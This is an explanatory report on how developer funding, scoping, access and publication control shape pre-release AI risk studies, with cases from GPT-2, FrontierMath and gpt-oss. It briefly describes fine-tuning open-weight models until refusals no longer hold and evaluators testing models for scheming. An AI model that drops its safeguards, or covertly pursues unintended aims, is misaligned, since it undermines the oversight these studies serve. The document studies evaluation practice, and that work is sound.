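# Independence and incentives in risk studies that AI developers commission before releasing a model

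## What a commissioned risk study is, and what a release stage needs from it

A commissioned risk study investigates how people could misuse an AI model. The model's developer pays for, invites or scopes the study before deciding on a release, and keeps some control over the work. University researchers, testing companies and non-profit groups carry out these studies. The results help the developer decide who gets the model and in what form. Of the forms of release, publishing the model's weights has the most lasting consequences.

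### Open weights and staged release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, explains that others can then reuse, modify or adapt the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests to it. The developer can log those requests, close an account, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

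A developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no one can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public, because people will have stored it or reposted it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It also cannot count on the model's refusals. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, which published two open-weight models of its own in 2026, does not treat refusal as a durable safeguard, because users can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) until it complies.

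Open-weight models are no longer far behind the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. If a developer releases a model with near-frontier abilities and the decision proves wrong, it cannot recall the model. But if it holds the model back, somebody else may publish an equivalent only a few months later.

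Staged release splits the decision to release a system into steps, and the developer uses the time between them to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives no standard length for these pauses, but says substantial research takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The steps may differ in model size, audience, or kind of access, which ranges from a hosted service to downloadable weights.

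A developer that widens access to a model in stages can reverse every step before the last. One that releases progressively larger models can't take back those it has published, and can only decide whether to release the next size up. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

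### Looking for misuse and waiting for it

Between release stages, a developer can learn about misuse by waiting for it to appear or by having someone look for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as harms already observed. It also recommends adverse event reporting, a system for collecting accounts of harm once a product is in use.

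Waiting to see how a model is misused has the advantage that actual attackers look for the ways to misuse it, while a commissioned study can test only the threats that somebody thought of. But waiting works least well for open weights, because their publisher sees only the misuse that becomes public, while the host of a closed model can search its own logs. Evidence of misuse after release also comes too late to change that release, though it can inform the next one. A commissioned study is the main way to get evidence about misuse while it can still change the release decision.

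### Whose study it is

Auditors in older industries classify audits by who does them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, gives the conventional scheme. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty, or someone that counterparty hires, does the audit. In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly independent" body engaged for the purpose does it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, instead classes in-house work as first-party, contracted work as second-party, and only independent work as third-party.

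A testing firm hired by a developer can therefore be a third party under the older scheme and a second party under the newer one. The newer usage is stricter and more informative. It requires a third party to have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, so a hired firm is a second party regardless of its reputation.

Many studies that carry an outside name are only partly independent. Raji and colleagues describe audits in which the company under audit selects and pays the auditor, determines scope and access, and has few obligations once it receives the results. They write that such an audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". Their examples come from software for screening job applicants. The vendor HireVue commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA, controlled its scope, publicized the results through its own public relations channels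 and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them. Another vendor, Pymetrics, took part in a "cooperative audit" in which it helped to frame the auditors' questions. Either audit may have been accurate, but an outside reader has little means of telling an accurate audit from one that merely suits the vendor.

A developer can influence a study at four points:

- **Money:** who chooses the evaluator and who pays.
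- **Question:** which threats the study covers and what kinds of conclusion it may draw.
- **Access:** which version of the model the evaluator gets, with what tools and for how long.
- **Publication:** who can read, edit or block the report before it appears.

Raji and colleagues' list of design features covers the same points and adds professional standards for auditors. Developers still decide who can examine their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that current third-party assessments vary substantially in scope, access, rigour and transparency. It counts the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an early example of this kind of review.

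### The GPT-2 release of 2019

The original case of a staged weight release with outside studies is GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in four sizes, which it measured in parameters (the number of weights). It published the smallest and withheld the rest, out of concern that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, give this timeline:

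| Stage (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement and technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the release report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report with partner findings; a stronger detector |

In the meantime, OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a language model. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs designed to bring out a model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after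 fine-tuning on specialised material, and whether a detector built for one model works on another.

The terms were fairly generous by the standards of the HireVue audit, and OpenAI published a summary of them. Partners received a free licence for internal research, limited to approved uses listed for each partner. They reported progress every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'. It was non-commercial, so the partners were not hired contractors, but it still restricted their research and publications. Members of the Cornell and Middlebury teams also co-authored OpenAI's release report, and on the strict definition they were not third parties.

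#### The credibility surveys

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the study that most influenced the final decision. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. The first round of surveys began on 24 July 2019, with 125 people for each version of the story, according to the methods appendix to the Cornell team's paper, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In this early work, a person selected the better outputs, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and said that results like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

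In the second round, Kreps and McCain used stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. Then 200 respondents per model each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the ratings and rescaled the totals to run from 1 to 10. The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Several respondents suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

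The smallest of the three models scored significantly lower than the other two. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant. When OpenAI announced the last stage, it wrote that the scores made it "more inclined to release" the full model, since the increase in credibility over the 774-million-parameter model seemed low.

That inference is weaker than it looks. A gap that is not statistically significant with 200 people per group may still be real, and Kreps and McCain themselves presumed that this one would become significant with more respondents. They also found that 19 of the 200 readers gave the full model's story perfect marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the next-largest model's. The stories all started from one sentence on one subject, so they are weak evidence about spam, phishing or abuse.

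The choice of baseline mattered more than any of this. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter model, which it had published three months earlier. The full model's advantage over the 355-million model was 0.84 points, more than four times its advantage over the 774-million one. Comparing a release with what is already available is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, the risk that the release adds. But when a developer releases progressively larger versions of a model, each version becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the developer can reach by small increments a model that it would have refused to publish all at once. The same research team's results had made OpenAI more cautious in August, when it looked at the level of credibility, and less cautious in November, when it looked at the increment. OpenAI had published nothing beforehand that settled which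 of the two it would use.

#### Extremist text and detection

The Middlebury team found more cause for concern. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and each model produced text in keeping with its ideology. There is no good measure of ideological consistency, so the researchers used two indirect ones, the most distinctive words in each model's output and a clustering of the outputs by topic. The four models separated fairly cleanly on both.

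The team then ran the texts through Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI that had not been trained on these models' output. In a small sample, Grover was much less accurate on text from the fine-tuned models. It still labelled nearly all human writing correctly, so even a few "machine" labels on one account's posts would be grounds for suspicion. But the team judged real-time detection of fake extremist text unrealistic for the time being. The team still had a linguistic analysis and a survey of experts and lay readers to do when OpenAI released the full model.

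OpenAI's own first, simple classifier detected text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, on samples where guessing would score 50%. A later detector reached about 95% on the full model, which OpenAI conceded was too low for a detector working alone. In August it had written that a system in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. At 95% accuracy, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if synthetic text is rare. If one post in a hundred on a platform is synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong.

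The release report has no appendix from Oregon or Texas. Solaiman and colleagues describe the Oregon probes as still in development and rely on OpenAI's own bias tests. The two largest models showed no significant difference in those tests, except in their preference for English and other languages in Latin script.

#### How OpenAI justified the last stage

Alongside the studies, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but few had much technical understanding, and it saw no sign that anyone was writing code for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring was limited, because state-backed groups, which are the most likely to have both the means and the motive, do not plan in public forums.

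Their conclusion lists beneficial uses, minimal evidence of planned misuse, the research on detection and bias, and collaboration with other researchers, and says that these findings "gave us confidence" to release the full model. OpenAI had already announced in August that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's finding or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change this plan. It did not specify what result would be bad enough to do so.

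The best argument for the release was that others could already build similar models, and it depended little on the partners' work. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group, from Brown University, had published a similar model. Other developers released larger models before November. Withholding the weights would therefore have protected very little, and the decision to release them was probably sound. But the episode does not show a commissioned study deciding anything. The favourable survey came with a baseline that favoured release, and the unfavourable findings on fine-tuning and detection did not slow the release.

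### Staged weight releases in 2025 and 2026

Developers now rarely stage the release of weights, and when they do, the staging is of a different kind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. The full GPT-2 weights came out 264 days after the announcement. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025 could all be downloaded the day they were announced. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

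Kimi K3 is a staged release in that access widened in steps, but the date of the second step was public in advance. The *Upcoming release* page on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, carried a countdown to 27 July and an offer to email people when the weights arrived. It mentioned no study that the step depended on. Meta launched its Muse Spark 1.2 model with closed weights in August 2026 and committed five days later to opening them, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gave the timetable as the next few weeks. Meta also gave its independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, which could in time make a step conditional on evidence.

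Thinking Machines comes closest to the older idea. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company released the weights of its larger model, Inkling, on launch day in July 2026 but held back those of the lighter Inkling-Small until after testing. With GPT-2, the smaller versions had come out first. Before release, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling, each for a different kind of harm. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, to see what they could do without their safeguards. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

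Thinking Machines proposes releasing future models in stages, from monitored access through hosted fine-tuning to open weights, with each stage conditional on evidence from the one before. It says it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

### What the decision needs

Part of that evidence concerns what a release would change, and for whom. Commey offers a simple way to write this down. Let *q* be the usefulness of a capability to some group of people, and λ the yearly rate at which that group would get hold of an adequate substitute anyway, by theft, purchase or another developer's release. Then the capability that an immediate release adds for the group, as it stands *t* years later, is

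*q* × e^(−λ*t*).

With Commey's illustrative rate of λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, 39% of the capability still counts as an addition after one year, because many of them would have found a substitute by then. For defenders, at 0.70, the share is 50%. For casual attackers who would never find a substitute, λ is close to zero and the release adds nearly the full amount. These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. The formula is still useful because it shows that the release decision depends on λ as well as *q*, while a typical misuse study estimates only part of *q*.

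The other thing a decision-maker needs to know is how far a reassuring result should move them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once there are three numbers to put in. The ones here are invented for illustration. Say there is a 20% chance, before any study, that a model is dangerous. A study detects the danger 80% of the time when it exists, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it does not. Of 1,000 models like this one, the outcomes would be:

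| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study finds danger | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Clean result | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A clean result, one that finds no danger above the threshold, leaves 760 models in play, of which 40 are dangerous. In symbols,

P(danger | clean) = (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%.

The first 0.20 is the prior chance that the model is dangerous, and the second is the chance that the study misses the danger. One clean result therefore lowers the estimated chance of danger from one in five to about one in nineteen.

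Waiting does worse on the same 20% prior. Suppose a developer only monitors public forums, and that this would reveal misuse 30% of the time if the model were dangerous and never raise a false alarm. Finding no misuse would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%.

The 5% depends on conditions that the developer can affect. If the evaluator has a reason to look less hard, or lacks the time or access to look properly, the 80% falls and a clean result means less. A narrow question doesn't change the calculation, but the 5% may then refer to a smaller danger than the one the public is worried about. The calculation also assumes that the result was certain to be published whichever way it came out.

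Whether 5% is low enough depends on the stakes. The odds are now 18 to 1 against danger, so if *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* is the benefit of releasing a harmless one, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only when *H* is less than 18 times *B*. Before the study, the limit was 4 times. For a capability that could contribute to mass casualties, the harm could well be more than 18 times the benefit. A developer can also hold the weights for another month, commission a second study, and publish if that one is clean too, but the second study is no use for this decision once the weights are published.

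## How paying for a study affects what it finds

An evaluator can make a study more reassuring without falsifying anything. Testing a model takes many small decisions, such as how long to keep trying after an attack fails or whether a half-useful answer counts as dangerous. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to settle them in the client's favour. In the worked example above, a clean result left about a 5% chance that the model was dangerous. If a more lenient evaluator detects danger 60% of the time instead of 80%, that chance rises to 10% (0.08 / 0.80), and the published report may look the same.

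### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for donations, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was then open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for evaluations and other research.

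Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay fair market value and refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. Apart from these fees, it refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

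Apollo began as a non-profit with philanthropic support, including a grant of $2,178,700 described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) announced at the same time that it had raised money from investors and was building a separate product arm to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. The product arm's first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so a developer could both commission evaluations from Apollo and buy its software. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved two seats on its planned board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission before other considerations.

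OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some decline payment, and no payment depends on the results. Its examples of outside work include a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular, a security company that announced $80 million in venture funding in September 2025. OpenAI does not say who declines, so readers cannot tell from its account whether it paid SecureBio or Irregular.

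Large commercial firms have now begun evaluating AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, and cites this as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for evaluations. The two companies had already announced a joint group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's corporate clients, and those sales would suffer if an evaluation found Claude unsafe.

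Charging a developer is not obviously worse than working for free. An evaluator that takes no fee spends charitable money, which may run out, on work that benefits a rich company. Apollo argues that a working evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators, as older industries do. But a fee gives the evaluator a reason to want to be hired again, and none of Apollo's rules removes that incentive.

### Influence without fraud

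A developer that picks its own evaluator can tilt the evidence without asking anyone to change a finding, even if every evaluator is honest. Honest evaluators differ in how suspicious they are and in how well they can get a model to do harmful things, and a developer that has worked with several of them will know which are least likely to find problems.

Developers do not always choose this way. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them credible partners but argued that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI still keeps some control over who takes part. Each member of the team from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, needs OpenAI's approval. The company can screen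 them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds but still let it turn individuals away.

The hope of being invited back affects evaluators whether or not they charge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). The remark is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, so it shows that some of them feel this pressure but not that it changed any report.

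Transluce's position shows how a developer can have leverage over an assessor without paying it a fee. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment for its six weeks at the company, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. The two plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027 but have not settled the terms, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the second. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would make at least some kinds of retaliation visible.

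The pressure grows when one client supplies much of an evaluator's income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen did this despite having a large practice and a reputation to protect. AI evaluators are less able to spread their risk across clients, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and most evaluators are small. An evaluator that loses access to one of these companies may lose much of what it studies as well as much of its income.

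Free access to models can create a conflict of interest, as a fee can. Barnes wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited the free access that several developers provide even when METR is not evaluating them. A group that refuses payment may still depend on a developer's goodwill for its everyday research. Buying access at the public price would reduce this dependence, but it would not give an evaluator access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

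Some of the incentives affect individual employees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators recruit from AI companies, and that former employees often hold shares they cannot yet sell. Someone whose savings are mostly in a developer's shares stands to lose money if they find its next model unsafe to release. Apollo's recusal rule addresses this, but it does less about future jobs, because a developer can make an offer after the evaluation is over. Barnes says METR competes directly with developers for staff, who could therefore expect much higher pay if they moved. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which are the usual ways of dealing with both problems.

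A developer may also want to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners cared about more than the money. But the founders of any small evaluation company now know that a good relationship with a developer could lead to a lucrative acquisition.

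Shared friends and beliefs can affect a study even when no money changes hands. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about catastrophe from AI. This influence may also work against developers. People who became evaluators because they expect AI to be dangerous may read an ambiguous result as a warning and raise a false alarm.

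The same circles also include investors in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR lists grants recommended by that fund among its support. This is a much weaker tie than a contract, since Tallinn does not choose which models METR tests. But an evaluator that refuses money from AI companies can still have financial links to them.

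### Evidence from drug and device studies

Nobody seems to have measured how much these pressures change AI risk studies. The best measurements of a similar effect come from medicine, where companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviews this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It updates a 2012 review and covers 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sources of funding.

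Lundh and colleagues pooled the comparisons as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in the sponsored group.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
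| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results, so some of the favourable slant was introduced when the studies were written up.

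Sloppy methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checklist for reviewing medical trials, and better on blinding (whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment). The checklist also covers whether the researchers assigned patients to groups at random and concealed the assignments, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which the checklist cannot explain.

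The checklist covers how well researchers carried out a trial, but a sponsor can also influence what the trial compares. A company can test its drug against a weak competing drug, or against a good one at too low a dose, and still run the trial flawlessly. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. OpenAI's choice of baseline for the GPT-2 survey mattered in the same way as a drug company's choice of competing drug.

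The comparison carries over to AI only in part. The papers in the review were observational, so some of the difference may come from companies choosing to test drugs that were already promising. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is stronger evidence that changing who pays can itself change what gets reported. More importantly, the review's clearest result concerns effectiveness, which drug companies hope to find, while the sponsor of an AI misuse study hopes to find nothing, more like a drug company studying side effects. For side effects, the review's estimate was higher, at 1.37, but the interval was so wide that it fits a large bias, no bias or a bias in the other direction.

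Drug trials, however, have protections that AI studies mostly lack. Companies have to register many trials in advance, regulators can demand the underlying data, and researchers broadly agree on what a proper trial looks like. If sponsorship is associated with more favourable results even under those conditions, it probably has some effect in a field with fewer rules and more room for judgement. The review therefore gives reason to expect bias in commissioned AI studies and to look for it in their design as well as their execution, but it doesn't justify applying a 27% correction to their results.

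### The FrontierMath episode

The best-known dispute about developer funding in AI measurement was over FrontierMath, a set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored over 25%.

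OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged this in a revised version of its paper around the time OpenAI announced o3, but many of the mathematicians did not know. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He wrote that Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI lab was providing funds, but had not done so systematically or named the lab. He called this a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

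Epoch AI explained later that month that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see both them and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. Epoch AI was still finalising a further set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions, so nobody outside the company could yet check whether OpenAI's access had contributed to o3's score.

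In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had announced in December. The gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the released model was different from the December one, OpenAI had used more computing power for its best score, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. But it looked suspicious because OpenAI had funded the problems, owned them, and announced its own result first.

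Epoch AI responded mainly with disclosure. Its *Funders* page now lists OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath and two further OpenAI projects from 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch AI has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, although it may leave out engagements under $30,000. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It still works for developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, and keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. But most of its income comes from grants and donations. The largest listed donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has given about $48 million since 2022, so Epoch AI could probably afford to lose any one developer as a client.

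FrontierMath tested capability rather than risk. A developer wants a high score on a capability test but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Seeing the questions in advance could help it raise a mathematics score. With a misuse test, it could train the model to refuse those particular questions, which would lower the score without removing the dangerous ability. Secret funding would do similar damage in both cases, because readers who do not know that the developer paid have no reason to ask what access it had to the questions.

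### When a developer wants the truth

Developers have good reasons to want accurate risk studies. A disaster traced to a model could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and the people who run these companies presumably do not want to cause one. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one already believes. It also says that outside reviewers' comments led it to change how it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for worst-case tests, which suggests that it wanted more than a certificate.

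The developer also has skills and equipment that are hard to replace. OpenAI had outsiders review its methods and results for gpt-oss rather than repeat the tests, because large worst-case experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. Some of the most useful studies would not happen if developers neither paid for them nor took part.

How far self-interest protects a study depends on who would bear the harm. Let *V* be what a release is worth to the developer, *H* the total harm if the model turns out to be dangerous, and *s* the share of that harm that falls on the developer. A stricter study changes the decision when it finds a danger that a weaker one would have missed. The developer then gives up *V* and avoids a loss of *sH*. Leaving aside the cost of the study and any extra false alarms, the developer gains from the stricter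 study only if

*sH* > *V*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release is worth $1 billion to the developer and a dangerous one would do $100 billion of harm. The developer gains from the stricter study if it expects to bear more than 1% of the harm. That may well be true for a hosted product with known customers, since the company keeps logs, injured people know whom to sue, and the public associates the failure with the product.

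Developers are less likely to bear the harm their models cause when the weights are open. People can misuse a downloaded model on private computers, and investigators may never learn which model it was. If several similar models are available, the blame spreads among their publishers. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits its share of the harm from the largest disasters. If a developer worth $20 billion released a model that did $1 trillion of harm, it would bear at most 2% of that harm, and doubling the harm would not make it any more careful. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm from advanced AI, and a common fund to select and pay assessors.

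Timing also gives developers a reason to prefer a less strict study. The benefits of release arrive within weeks, while the harm is uncertain and may come years later under different management. A developer loses more by delaying if it has already announced a date or a rival is about to release a model. Developers are more likely to consider the findings fairly if the study begins several months before the decision than if it ends the day before launch, because they still have time to fix a problem instead of cancelling the release.

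A developer protects its reputation by avoiding disasters, but until one happens, a reassuring report also helps its reputation, and customers can rarely tell a thorough study from a lenient one. A company that fears releasing a dangerous model can learn about the risks from a demanding private test and still publish only the results of a more lenient one.

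## How the choice of question limits what a study can show

An honest and careful evaluator can still produce a misleading study if the developer asks a narrower question than the one it must answer to decide on release. That decision concerns everything people might do with the weights, but a study covers only the harms, attackers and comparisons within its scope. Finding no problems within that scope is almost no evidence about the rest.

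In the earlier worked example, 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and a model with a clean result had about a 5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose now that only 100 of the 200 are dangerous in a way the study covers. The study catches 80 of these and misses 20. It flags only ten of the other 100, by accident, at the same 10% false-alarm rate as for harmless models. The study then gives clean results to 720 harmless models and 110 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger after a clean result is 110 / 830, or about 13%, even though the evaluator has worked just as well as before.

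OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a good case for examining these choices because OpenAI published its method and its replies to outside reviewers, and one reviewer published its own account.

### What OpenAI tested

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight text models, the larger of which has 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The threshold that mattered for this release is called High. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat.

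*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find the worst that someone could do with the larger model. The team made versions that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them further in biology or cybersecurity. This was an advance on the usual practice of reporting how often the released model refuses. The team left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High capability level in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

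They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the fine-tuned model scored no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see what the release would add to what anyone could already download. The results below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used slightly different versions of the model.

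| Test of the fine-tuned model | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge, multiple choice | About level | Level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Long questions on biological threats | Below | Within noise of all three | Above (about 20%) |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab protocols | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
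| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | Below | Clearly above | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 | Not reported as an average |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points below | Not compared | No baseline |
| Attacks on simulated networks, unaided | Both 0% | Not compared | No baseline |

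Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per hacking puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

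The comparison with other open-weight models became more favourable to releasing gpt-oss while the study was under way. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they performed close to gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished the study before those two releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

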